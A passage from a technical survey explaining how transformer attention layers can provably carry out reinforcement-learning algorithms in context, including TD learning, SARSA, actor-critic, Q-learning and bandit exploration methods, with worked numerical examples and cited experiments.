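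The two-state loop does not have this asymmetry. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that the average TD update is a true gradient when every move is as frequent in the long run as its reverse, as in that loop. The function it descends measures how far the estimates are from the true values, which the learner does not know. When moves are not reversible, Liu and Olshevsky show that the average TD step with linear features makes as much progress towards its end point as a gradient step on a certain quadratic function. This helps explain why TD converges in that setting.

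The construction adapts an earlier one for regression from *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. In the earlier construction, each token holds an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, and a linear attention layer performs one gradient step on the squared prediction error. The layer subtracts the model's new predictions from the targets instead of storing the fitted model, just as the TD network keeps only the errors. It also reads out the prediction for the query with the same change of sign.

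In regression, the data include the targets, but a TD target depends partly on the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. To include that estimate, the construction needs the discounted features in the prompt and the second block of $Q$. When $\gamma = 0$, those features are zero and the second block has no effect, so the network performs gradient descent on the error in predicting the immediate reward.

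The first layer performs such a step whatever the discount is, because all its value estimates are still zero. Wang and colleagues prove that a one-layer network can therefore make its single TD update without the second block of $Q$. This also means a one-layer network cannot show bootstrapping, the use of one value estimate to improve another. Bootstrapping begins at the second layer, when A's value first changes.

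### Changing the algorithm

Small changes to the construction produce other methods of policy evaluation. To get residual gradient, the method that descends the squared TD error, Wang and colleagues fill in the second row of $Q$:

$$Q = \alpha \begin{bmatrix} -I & I & 0 \\ I & -I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The attention weight on transition $i$ in the query column becomes $-\alpha(\phi_{i-1} - \gamma\phi_i)^\top\phi_q$, so an error now also affects the state the agent reached. This simple version of residual gradient gives biased answers when the next state is random. TD and residual gradient differ only in $Q$, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues the learned weights were close to the TD version.

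To implement TD($\lambda$), the layer uses a different mask. In ordinary attention, a token's key sets the weight on that token's value vector. The new mask also pairs the error from step $i$ with the key from each earlier step $k$, scaling each pair by $\lambda^{i-k}$. Each error then updates $w$ in proportion to the decaying sum $e_i = \lambda e_{i-1} + \phi_{i-1}$ instead of $\phi_{i-1}$ alone.

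Standard TD($\lambda$) uses a decay of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, so the mask must contain powers of $\gamma\lambda$ to reproduce it. In the two-state example, standard TD(1) requires a mask entry of 0.5, and the values after one layer are $(0.25, 0.5)$. The reward reaches A one layer earlier than under plain TD. But the mask is fixed by the architecture, so a network with the original mask could not learn this construction by training $P$ and $Q$.

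Average-reward TD needs more machinery. It has no discount, and it measures each reward against the average so far, $\bar r_j$:

$$\delta_j = R_j - \bar r_j + w^\top\phi_j - w^\top\phi_{j-1}.$$

The prompt has an extra row of zeros that serves as memory, and each layer has a second attention head. One head reads the reward row through a mask that subtracts the running average. The other reads the memory row, which holds the part of each error that depends on $w$. The layer adds the two results and writes the sum to the memory row.

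The separate row keeps the original rewards intact. If the layers overwrote the rewards with TD errors, as they do in the basic construction, the next layer would subtract a running average of errors rather than of rewards.

### The comparison with recurrent networks

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ask whether a recurrent network could run TD in the same way. They start with a linear one, whose hidden state is a weighted sum of its past inputs. After $n$ inputs its output has the form

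$$\hat v = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} u_t^\top x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the column for one transition and the vectors $u_t$ depend only on the network's weights. TD has to multiply parts of the input together, such as a reward by the similarity between a recorded state and the query. A sum of this form contains no such products, and stacking more linear layers does not create them. Linear attention does contain them, because the attention weights are themselves products of inputs.

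Wang and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks with common nonlinear functions cannot run TD either, but they do not prove it. They trained a three-layer network with four hidden units per layer on 4,000 random variants of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which the agent moves forward one or two states at a time. The network's error fell over the first 1,000 tasks and then stayed low, but it rose when they gave the trained network longer contexts, both on Boyan's chains and on another type of task. The network had learned something about typical values but did not use additional experience to improve its estimates.

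The proof for linear networks is sound, but the experiment provides little evidence about recurrent networks in general, because four hidden units per layer leave very little room to summarise a record. The recurrent agents of 2016 were larger and used gated units, which multiply signals together, and they did improve with experience. Nonlinear networks with enough units can also approximate products, so the suspicion is unlikely to hold for large ones.

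### What the construction takes for granted

Linear attention is the most obvious simplification. Xie and colleagues give a construction that uses softmax attention and also doesn't need the discounted next-state features in the prompt.

In the linear construction, each input column already contains a state, its discounted successor and the reward, whereas an ordinary record would present them as separate tokens. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* addresses the same problem in regression and proves that one attention layer can copy a target into the token that holds its input. Trained two-layer networks appeared to learn this, since the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the error dropped, but this training worked only with softmax in the first layer. A similar layer might assemble the columns for TD, but it would also have to apply the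 discount, and Theorem 1 does not cover that step.

The features also come from outside the network. With one-hot features, experience in one state has no direct effect on the value of another, and the network learns about A from B only because A leads to B. Better features would let it generalise between similar states, but with poor ones it might be unable to represent the true values. For regression, the gradient-descent paper shows that feed-forward layers can compute features for a later attention layer to use. A large model running TD would need something similar to turn text or images into useful state features.

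Finally, the policy is fixed. Liang and Lai (2026) point out in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* that the network outputs only the value of the query state, so it cannot direct further interaction with the task. Even perfect state values would not identify which action leads to the better state.

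## Softmax attention, network depth and written reasoning as repeated value updates

Softmax attention weights are always positive and sum to one, so a softmax layer cannot use raw inner products of features as the linear construction does. Xie and colleagues therefore changed the learning rule to suit the attention. Their rule, weighted softmax TD, has no weight vector $w$. It keeps a value estimate for each state in the record and updates it by

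$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\, K(S_{k-1}, s), \qquad K(S_{k-1}, s) = \frac{\exp g(s, S_{k-1})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp g(s, S_{m-1})}.$$

Here $\delta_k = R_k + \gamma v_l(S_k) - v_l(S_{k-1})$ is the TD error of transition $k$, and $g$ scores how similar two states are. In the network, $g$ is the inner product of the two states' feature vectors and $\alpha$ is 1. Each state's value then changes by a weighted average of all the TD errors in the record, with the most weight on errors from similar states.

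### Two heads and a shift

Each column of the prompt holds the features $x_{k-1}$ of the state the agent left, the reward $R_k$ and two memory cells that start at zero. After $l$ layers, the cells hold $\gamma v_l(S_k)$, the discounted value of the state the agent reached, and $v_l(S_{k-1})$, the value of the state it left. The next layer adds the first cell to the reward and subtracts the second, which gives the TD error.

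The current-value head averages these errors with the weights $K$ and adds the result to the second cell. The first cell also needs updating, because the next state's value has changed too. The state the agent reaches in transition $k$ is the one it leaves in transition $k+1$, so the correction for the first cell is one column to the right. The target-value head computes the same averages, multiplies them by $\gamma$ and moves each one a column to the left.

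Take the earlier two-state record, in which the agent moves from A to B with reward 0 and back to A with reward 1, with a discount of 0.5. With one-hot features, a state's score is 1 with itself and 0 with the other state, so the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The TD errors start at 0 and 1, and one layer produces these entries:

| | A to B | B to A | Query (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
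| Discounted next value | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Current value | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The 0.37 in the first column is half of B's new value of 0.73. The new TD errors are $0 + 0.37 - 0.27 = 0.10$ and $1 + 0.13 - 0.73 = 0.40$, and the next layer averages them.

Because of the shift, the transitions must be in their original order and the query must be the state where the record ends. The linear construction has neither restriction, since each of its columns already contains the next state's features. The shift is also built into the architecture. Xie and colleagues show that the two heads are equivalent to a single softmax head followed by a fixed shift with no learned parameters. An ordinary transformer would have to learn to find the neighbouring column from positional information, and the theorem does not cover that learning.

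Xie and colleagues compared the network with the formula over ten layers on 50 random prompts, and the two agreed to numerical precision. The two still agreed when three other weighting functions replaced the softmax, so the layout of the prompt and the two memory cells matter more to the result than the softmax.

### Linear and tabular TD as special cases

Linear and tabular TD are special cases of a rule in which a TD error $\delta$ at state $S$ changes the value of every state $y$ by $\alpha\,\delta\,\kappa(S, y)$, where $\kappa$ measures the similarity between the two states. Linear TD adds $\alpha\delta\phi(S)$ to $w$, which changes the value of $y$ by $\alpha\delta\,\phi(S)^\top\phi(y)$, so its $\kappa$ is the inner product of the feature vectors. Tabular TD keeps a separate estimate for each state, so its $\kappa$ is 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise.

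If $g = \log \kappa$, the softmax weights equal $\kappa$ divided by its sum over the record. As a state's score with itself grows, the update approaches the tabular case, in which the state's value moves by the average of the errors from its own visits. The match is looser for linear TD, because the inner products must all be positive and dividing by their sum gives each state its own step size.

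The difference matters when a softmax network has to reproduce a linear rule. Liang and Lai trained networks to copy SARSA, a TD rule for the values of actions, and then had them learn new tasks. Linear attention reached an average return of 0.404, against 0.403 for SARSA, but softmax attention with one or two heads never exceeded 0.14. A softmax head cannot represent the SARSA update exactly. The theorem of Xie and colleagues therefore shows that softmax attention can run a TD rule designed for it, but not that it can run any TD rule.

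Weighted softmax TD also evaluates only a fixed policy. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) and *PolicyAttention* (Sui, Tang and Chen, 2026) instead use the softmax to compare actions.

### How distinct the states must be

Averaging errors across states can spread a correction to states that don't need it. Let $M(s, s')$ be the total weight that state $s$ gives to errors from visits to $s'$. In a long record it approaches

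$$M(s, s') = \frac{\mu(s')\exp(x(s)^\top x(s'))}{\sum_u \mu(u)\exp(x(s)^\top x(u))},$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$. Xie and colleagues assume that every state satisfies

$$M(s,s) \ge \frac{1+\gamma}{2} + c$$

for some margin $c > 0$. They call this a contraction condition because it guarantees that each layer shrinks the largest error in the values.

The threshold comes from bounding the error that can remain after one layer. The layer leaves a share $1 - M(s,s)$ of the state's own error uncorrected. Errors from other states can add at most the same amount, and errors in the next states' values can add at most $\gamma$. The total, $2(1 - M(s,s)) + \gamma$, is below 1 only if $M(s,s)$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/2$.

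At $\gamma = 0.9$, more than 95% of each state's weight must fall on its own visits. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 99.5%. With five equally common states and one-hot features, a state's score with itself is 1 higher than its score with each of the others, which puts only about 40% of its weight on its own visits. To pass 95%, this gap must exceed about 4.3. Rarely visited states need a larger gap, because $\mu(s)$ multiplies their weight.

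The condition is harder to meet when two states have similar features. If their features are identical and the agent visits them equally often, each state's attention weight on itself can't exceed half, so the condition fails at any discount. The network then makes the same correction to both states at every layer and never separates them. In the two-state loop, identical features would bring both estimates to 1, although the true values are about 0.67 and 1.33.

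The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With one-hot features, 73% of each looped state's weight is on itself, just below the 75% required for a discount of 0.5. The values still converge to the true ones, reaching 0.45 and 1.05 after two layers.

### Depth as a number of updates

If each layer performs one update, a deeper network should give more accurate values. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Jiuqi Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves this for the earlier linear construction. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

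Their proof assumes that the dynamics of the task are known. Instead of sampled transitions, the prompt lists every state once, with its one-hot features, its reward and the average of its possible next states' features, weighted by their probabilities. Writing $r$ for the list of rewards and $P$ for the table of transition probabilities, each pass through the layer computes

$$w_{l+1} = r + \gamma P w_l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_L = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} (\gamma P)^k r .$$

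After $L$ passes, the network has computed the expected discounted reward from the first $L$ steps. It omits the reward from all later steps, which is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest absolute true value, so the error goes to zero as $L$ grows. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound falls below 10% after 22 passes and to about 4% after the 30 passes used in the experiments. At $\gamma = 0.99$, getting below 10% takes about 230 passes.

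With this prompt, the network also carries out a model-based method, because it receives the transition probabilities and solves for the values by repeated substitution. The same weights perform TD when the prompt contains sampled transitions. We may therefore need to know a network's input as well as its weights to tell which kind of algorithm it runs.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the complete list of states and average next features required by their proof is rarely available in practice. In their experiments, they trained looped networks on such lists but tested them on sampled records from new tasks, and the error fell as the records grew longer.

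For softmax attention, Xie and colleagues prove a result that does not assume known dynamics. If the contraction condition holds and a long enough record visits every state, then with probability at least $1 - \eta$

$$\max_s |v_L(s) - v_\pi(s)| \le (1-c)^L \max_s |v_0(s) - v_\pi(s)| + c_1\sqrt{\frac{\log(c_2/\eta)}{n}} .$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the task, and $c_1$ also grows as the margin $c$ shrinks. The first term is the error left from the starting values, and it falls with depth. The second is an error floor due to the limited record. The recorded transitions may not be typical of the task, and processing them repeatedly does not correct that. Quadrupling the number of transitions roughly halves the floor.

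The guaranteed progress per layer is modest. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the margin must be below 0.05, so the bound on the first term takes at least 14 layers to halve. Actual progress can be faster because the bound is for the worst case.

### Writing the updates down

A network can also repeat an update by writing down its result and reading it back. Language models do something similar when they produce a chain of thought, intermediate text written before an answer. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) study a simple mathematical version of this with a single layer of linear attention in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*.

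The prompt has the same transition columns as the earlier linear construction, but its final column holds the current weight vector instead of a query state:

$$Z_k = \begin{bmatrix} x_0 & \cdots & x_{n-1} & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ \gamma x_1 & \cdots & \gamma x_n & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ R_1 & \cdots & R_n & 1 & \cdots & 1 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & w_0 & \cdots & w_k \end{bmatrix}.$$

The process starts with only $w_0 = 0$. The layer computes a new final column containing $w_{k+1}$, appends it to the prompt, and runs again on the longer prompt.

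In this construction, the attention weight between transition $j$ and the final column is the TD error itself:

$$R_{j+1} + \gamma w_k^\top x_{j+1} - w_k^\top x_j .$$

The 1 in the final column picks out the reward, and $w_k$ multiplies the two sets of features. The layer then sums the vectors $x_j$, weighted by these errors, multiplies the sum by $\alpha/n$ and adds it to $w_k$, which is exactly one batch TD update.

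This construction uses the errors as attention weights and the features as content, whereas the linear construction in the previous section used attention weights for similarity and passed the errors along as content. It also outputs a whole weight vector, so multiplying that vector by any state's features gives that state's value. On the two-state record with a step size of 1, the first three vectors it writes contain the same values that the linear construction reached after one, two and three layers.

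The earlier vectors stay in the prompt, but each update uses only the record and the latest vector. Writing each result into the prompt lets the model apply the same layer again, so the number of updates no longer depends on the number of layers.

### The error floor

The error measure in this theorem is based on the average TD update. Write $u(w) = \mathbb{E}[\delta(w)\,x]$ for the update that the weights $w$ would receive on average over the long run, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$. The measure is $\mathcal{L}(w) = u(w)^\top \Sigma^{-1} u(w)$, which is zero exactly when TD has nothing left to correct on average. For a small enough step size and a long enough record, Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

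$$\mathcal{L}(w_k) \le c_3\left[(1-\rho)^k\, \mathcal{L}(w_0) + \varepsilon^2\right].$$

Each written vector reduces the first term by the same proportion. The rate $\rho$ is proportional to the step size and can be very small when the discount is close to 1 or when some features nearly duplicate others. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.05, 45 written vectors reduce this term by 90%.

The second term does not depend on how much the network writes. The layer can only average over the $n$ transitions in its prompt, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far those averages may be from the long-run ones. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, $\varepsilon^2$ scales as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features, so doubling $n$ roughly halves the error floor. Because successive states are correlated, the prompt contains somewhat less information than $n$ independent transitions would.

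As the network writes more, its vectors approach the TD solution for the record, which may differ from the solution for the task. After about $\frac{1}{\rho}\log(\mathcal{L}(w_0)/\varepsilon^2)$ vectors, the first term is no larger than the second, and further writing has little guaranteed benefit. The second term disappears when the prompt contains the exact dynamics, as in the looped-transformer proof.

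### How far this is from prose reasoning

The written vectors differ greatly from the reasoning that a language model writes in prose. Each vector is a list of exact numbers that goes straight back into the input, so the theorem does not involve choosing tokens. A language model normally has to choose its next token from a fixed vocabulary, often by sampling from its predicted probabilities. One token cannot hold a whole weight vector, and a bad choice can make the rest of the reasoning wrong.

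Some language models reason in ways closer to the theorem but still sample tokens from a vocabulary. The looped models in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) update their internal vectors several times before sampling each token from the final result. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), models learn to reason in reserved abstract tokens instead of prose, but these are also discrete symbols.

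The theorem also assumes linear attention, a prompt with separate slots for features, rewards and weights, and a fixed policy to evaluate. Xie and colleagues motivate their work with language models that improve over repeated prompts with rewards, but they do not analyse one. Their proof shows that writing intermediate results can give a shallow network more rounds of TD, but not that a language model's sentences carry out TD updates or that its reasoning improves for this reason.

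## From estimating values to improving a policy

Besides evaluating a fixed policy, an agent that learns by trial and error must compare the available actions and change its choices. Each change alters the experience the agent collects and the values it is trying to estimate, so the agent has to start evaluating again from new data.

Control methods need to compare actions, so they often estimate action values instead of state values. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Liang and Lai constructed linear-attention layers for two textbook control methods: SARSA, which learns action values, and actor-critic, which learns both a policy and state values.

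### SARSA in one layer

SARSA takes its name from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. It estimates the value of an action as $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the features now describe a state and an action together. After a window of $n$ steps, it makes the update

$$w' = w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[R_{i+1} + \gamma w^\top\phi_i^+ - w^\top\phi_i\big]\,\phi_i ,$$

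where $\phi_i = \phi(S_i, A_i)$ and $\phi_i^+ = \phi(S_{i+1}, A_{i+1})$. The bracket is the TD error $\delta_i$ for action values. It uses the next action that the agent actually took, so the estimates follow the policy in use.

The prompt holds one column per transition and a final column for the current weight vector:

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & 0 \\ \gamma\phi_0^+ & \cdots & \gamma\phi_{n-1}^+ & 0 \\ R_1 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & w \end{bmatrix}.$$

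The layer works like the chain-of-thought construction for policy evaluation, with state-action features in place of state features. The attention weight on each transition is again its TD error. The value matrix copies $\alpha\phi_i$ into the rows that hold $w$, so the final column then holds exactly $w'$.

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, left and right, with one-hot features and $w = (0.5, 0.4)$. Left is the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 0, tries right and receives a reward of 1, and then chooses left again. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the errors are $0 + 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ and $1 + 0.25 - 0.4 = 0.85$. The layer outputs $(0.47, 0.485)$, which makes right the greedy action.

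The theorem guarantees that the layer's output equals the SARSA update. As with SARSA itself, an update may not improve the policy, because one unrepresentative window can move the estimates in the wrong direction.

### Actor-critic and the score function

An actor-critic method stores its policy separately from its values. The actor is a weight vector $\lambda$ that rates each action by $\lambda^\top\phi_\pi(s,a)$, and a softmax over these ratings gives the action probabilities $\pi_\lambda(a \mid s)$. The critic is a weight vector $w$ that estimates state values as $w^\top\phi_V(s)$. Both learn from the critic's TD error, $\delta_i = R_{i+1} + \gamma w^\top\phi_V(S_{i+1}) - w^\top\phi_V(S_i)$:

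$$w' = w + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\delta_i\,\phi_V(S_i), \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,\delta_i\, g_\lambda(S_i, A_i).$$

The score function $g_\lambda$ is the direction in which a change to $\lambda$ most quickly raises the log-probability of the action taken. For a softmax policy, it equals that action's features minus the average features of all available actions, weighted by their current probabilities:

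$$g_\lambda(s,a) = \phi_\pi(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_\lambda(b \mid s)\,\phi_\pi(s,b).$$

With two equally likely actions and one-hot features, the score for going left is $(0.5, -0.5)$. If going left turned out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes left more likely and right less likely.

In this version, each transition column also contains the score term $\gamma^i g_\lambda(S_i, A_i)$, computed in advance, and the final column holds both $\lambda$ and $w$. The attention weights are again the TD errors. The value matrix copies the critic's features into the rows for $w$ and the score terms into the rows for $\lambda$, so one attention head updates both vectors in a single pass.

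### The closed loop

Liang and Lai turn these updates into an agent by running the layer in a loop. The current weights define a policy, which acts for 20 steps. A program writes those steps and the weights into a new prompt, and the layer outputs updated weights, which define the policy for the next 20 steps. The SARSA policy takes the highest-valued action but explores at random 10% of the time. The actor-critic policy samples from its softmax, with the same amount of random exploration.

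They tested the loop on 100 random tasks that the layers had not seen in training, each with nine states, four actions and a discount of 0.5. They compared each transformer with an analytical teacher, which runs the update formula directly in an identical loop. After 100 updates, or 2,000 steps of experience, the SARSA transformer averaged a return of 0.41 and its teacher 0.42. These runs are separate from the comparison of attention types described earlier. After 3,000 updates, or 60,000 steps, the actor-critic transformer and its teacher both averaged 0.39.

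Actor-critic may have needed so many updates partly because of the factor $\gamma^i$. At a discount of 0.5, the tenth transition in a window affects the actor only 0.2% as much as the first, so most of each window barely changes the actor.

Liang and Lai also compared the loops with an oracle, the best policy computed from the true transitions and rewards. The loops' returns rose towards the oracle's but did not reach them. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the linear features, because the teacher falls short too. The teacher's shortfall shows that poor imitation is not the cause. But the SARSA experiment used 36 random features for 36 state-action pairs, and that many features can almost certainly represent any table of action values. The fixed step size, the limited number of updates and the constant exploration are more likely explanations.

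The same frozen SARSA layer also worked on a three-by-three grid with a penalty square, or cliff, in the centre. After 100 updates, its greedy policy took 4.56 steps on average to reach the goal, the same as the teacher's. The best possible average was 4.50, and a random policy needed 52.84. The layer had not been trained on any grids, and the test used no discounting. This is good evidence that the layer applies a general update rule, although the change of discount was easy to handle because the prompt supplies the features of the next state and action already multiplied by $\gamma$, so the layer doesn't need $\gamma$ as a separate input.

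### How much happens inside the forward pass

Any agent gets new states and rewards from its environment, so that part of the loop must stay outside the network. In these constructions, the surrounding program also computes the features, evaluates and compares the actions, decides when to explore, and stores $w$ between passes. The layer performs the learning step of a control algorithm by computing the TD errors and adding the correction, but it does not choose an action.

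The record in the prompt does not grow, either. It holds only the latest 20 transitions, and anything learned from earlier ones reaches the layer through $w$. If the program reset $w$ before every pass, the agent would never learn more than one update's worth. The recurrent agents of 2016 also carried a summary of the past from step to step, but training determined what their hidden state contained. Here, the designers chose a SARSA weight vector as the summary and reserved a place for it in the prompt.

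Liang and Lai tested how much the actor-critic result depends on the prepared prompt by replacing the precomputed scores with the raw features of the action taken. The average return levelled off at about 0.31, against 0.39 for the teacher, and tripling the number of training tasks to 15,000 raised it only to 0.32. The critic's update was still exact, but the actor learned a much weaker version of its update. Calculating the score requires the features of the actions the agent did not take, which the new prompt left out. Even with those features, the layer would need to compute the policy's probabilities, which involve exponentials that linear attention does not compute.

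### Comparing actions with softmax attention

Mo and colleagues move one comparison of actions into the network with a construction for Q-learning. Q-learning replaces the value of the next action taken with the value of the best next action:

$$\delta_i = R_{i+1} + \gamma\max_{a} w^\top\phi(S_{i+1}, a) - w^\top\phi_i .$$

The target therefore doesn't depend on what the agent did next. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning it can learn about a good policy from records of a worse one if the records cover enough states and actions.

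The network has two layers. The prompt gives each transition extra tokens, one for every action available in the next state. In the first layer, the transition attends only to these tokens, with scores equal to the estimated action values divided by a temperature $\tau$. This layer averages the actions' features, giving most of the weight to the best action when $\tau$ is small. For two actions with estimated values of 0.5 and 0.3, the averaged value is about 0.45 at $\tau = 0.2$ and 0.496 at $\tau = 0.05$. The second layer uses linear attention to compute the TD errors and update $w$, much as in the SARSA construction.

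On unseen tasks, the trained network achieved returns close to those of the softened Q-learning rule it imitated, and a higher average return than ordinary Q-learning with the same step size. But the network compares candidates only to build the learning target. An external program still chooses the agent's next action, supplies $w$ and every candidate's features, and fixes which tokens can attend to which.

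Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, give a Q-learning construction that also selects the greedy action. It stores the whole table of action values in one memory vector per action,

$$c_a = \sum_s Q(s,a)\,u_s ,$$

where the vectors $u_s$ for different states are perpendicular and have length 1. The inner product of $c_a$ with $u_s$ therefore recovers $Q(s,a)$. The first of two layers looks up the value of the action just taken and of every action in the next state. The second attends to the highest of the next values, which gives both the maximum for the update and the greedy action to take next. The network's output is then added to the memory vector of the action just taken, which changes that one entry of the table. The proof assumes infinitely sharp attention and omits the usual rescaling of vectors between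 layers.

They also trained a four-layer transformer with this memory to predict the greedy choices of a Q-learning agent on random tasks with up to eight states and four actions. Given the Q-learner's own experience, it predicted the greedy action correctly on 87% of steps. When it chose the actions itself, apart from a random 20%, it earned 44% of the best possible return, compared with 55% for Q-learning and 29% for a random policy. The random actions came from outside the network, and without them every learner they tested, including Q-learning, did about as badly as a random policy.

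### Changing the policy without action values

A network can also convert rewards directly into action probabilities. In Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, a single linear-attention layer does this for bandits. Its prompt contains only the past choices and their rewards, with no weight vector from a previous pass. In the simplest version, it computes a score for each arm $a$ after $t$ pulls,

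$$s_a = \frac{c}{t}\sum_{k:\,A_k = a}(r_k - \lambda),$$

where $c$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ is now a fixed number that acts as a threshold. The attention weight on a past pull is $r_k - \lambda$, so a reward above the threshold raises the arm's score and one below it lowers the score. A softmax over the scores gives the policy, and the surrounding program mixes in some uniformly random choices.

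The layer matched this rule almost exactly on new ten-armed bandits. But the rule can be a weak learner, because an arm's score stays bounded however long the record gets. The score equals $c$ times the arm's share of the pulls times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the threshold. With $c = 1$, a threshold of 0.5 and two arms that average 0.8 and 0.4, the scores eventually differ by at most 0.3, and the policy picks the better arm no more than about 57% of the time. A larger $c$ would make the policy favor the better arm more strongly, but Yu and colleagues need a small $c$ to guarantee that the effect of one corrupted reward fades away.

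Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, apply a similar idea to language models whose prompts list earlier answers with their scores. Their linear-attention layer adds the answers' vectors $y_i$ to the current internal vector $h$, weighted by their scores $r_i$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i .$$

They compare this with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which changes a network's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The match is exact only if the mean is subtracted from the scores and the output layer is as simple as possible. Even then, the update changes the internal vector for the next answer, not the network's weights. With softmax attention, every attention weight is positive, so a bad answer still pulls $h$ towards itself, though less strongly than a good one does.

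In tests of five open language models on reading-comprehension and mathematics datasets, answers with higher listed scores became relatively more likely, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores among the answers reduced the correlations to nearly zero, so the models responded to the scores. This is consistent with a policy-gradient step, but also with a model that copies features of the highest-scoring answers.

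A transformer trained by Q-learning does not necessarily run Q-learning in context. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to estimate action values from a task's history. The training target is the reward plus the network's own highest estimate for the next step. They then freeze the weights, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate as its history grows. When the training data came from random behaviour, this worked better than training the transformer to imitate the recorded actions. The forward pass ranks actions from the raw history without a supplied weight vector, so it covers more of the control problem than the SARSA layer does. But the Q-learning updates take place during training, and Lin and colleagues explicitly do not claim that each attention layer performs one.

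## How a transformer can emulate exploration algorithms

In most of the control constructions so far, the agent explores only because a program outside the network replaces some of its actions with random ones. Random exploration ignores the record, so it tries an action known to be bad as often as one it has barely tested. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods and Thompson sampling use the record to decide which actions are worth testing. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove that transformers can run versions of both. (This is Licong Lin, not the Lin of *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*.)

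### When to try an arm that looks worse

Suppose a learner has pulled arm A four times, with an average reward of 0.5, and arm B once, with a reward of 0.4. A greedy learner chooses A because its average is higher. But B may be the better arm, and the greedy learner may never pull it again to find out.

UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average. If the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, the average of $n$ rewards typically misses the true value by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which can serve as the bonus:

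$$\text{A: } 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 4} = 1.0, \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 1} = 1.4.$$

UCB therefore pulls B. If the reward is 0, B's average drops to 0.2 and its score to about 0.91, so UCB returns to A. An arm can score highly because its past rewards were high or because it has been pulled only a few times. In the second case, pulling it soon corrects the score.

With a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, an arm's score changes only when the learner pulls it, so a few unlucky rewards can make UCB stop pulling the best arm for good. Standard versions multiply the bonus by $\sqrt{\log t}$, where $t$ counts all pulls so far. The score of an arm that isn't being pulled then rises slowly until the learner tries it again.

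Thompson sampling turns the same uncertainty into probabilities of pulling each arm. If the learner starts by treating all average rewards as equally likely, its belief about A's average is now a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and its belief about B's has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws one value from each curve and pulls the arm with the higher draw, so it pulls B 46% of the time. With the same averages after 400 pulls of each arm, it would pull B 8% of the time.

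Lin and colleagues included a greedy learner in their simulations that tried each arm once and then always chose the one with the highest average reward. It made better choices than UCB and Thompson sampling early on, but its average shortfall per pull never shrank to zero.

### LinUCB as regression spread over layers

Two of the constructions are for linear bandits, in which each action is a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers and its average reward is $a^\top w^*$ for an unknown vector $w^*$. Trying one action therefore gives information about similar ones. On each of $T$ rounds, the learner chooses among $m$ actions. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which the actions are one-hot vectors.

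LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, estimates $w^*$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. It then scores every available action:

$$\hat w = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_j r_j a_j, \qquad v_k = a_k^\top \hat w + \alpha\sqrt{a_k^\top \Lambda^{-1} a_k}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_j a_j a_j^\top .$$

The square root is the confidence width, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With one-hot actions, each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ is an arm's pull count plus $\lambda$, so an arm pulled $n$ times has width $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, the scores in the example become 0.85 for A and 0.91 for B. LinUCB can also score an action it has never tried. The action $(0.6, 0.8)$, which mixes the features of A and B, scores $0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03$, so LinUCB would choose it over both.

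Each round takes up two tokens in the network's input. One lists the available actions and has empty slots for intermediate results, and the other holds the chosen action and its reward. The layers use ReLU attention, in which the weight is $\max(0, q\cdot k)$ divided by the number of tokens read so far.

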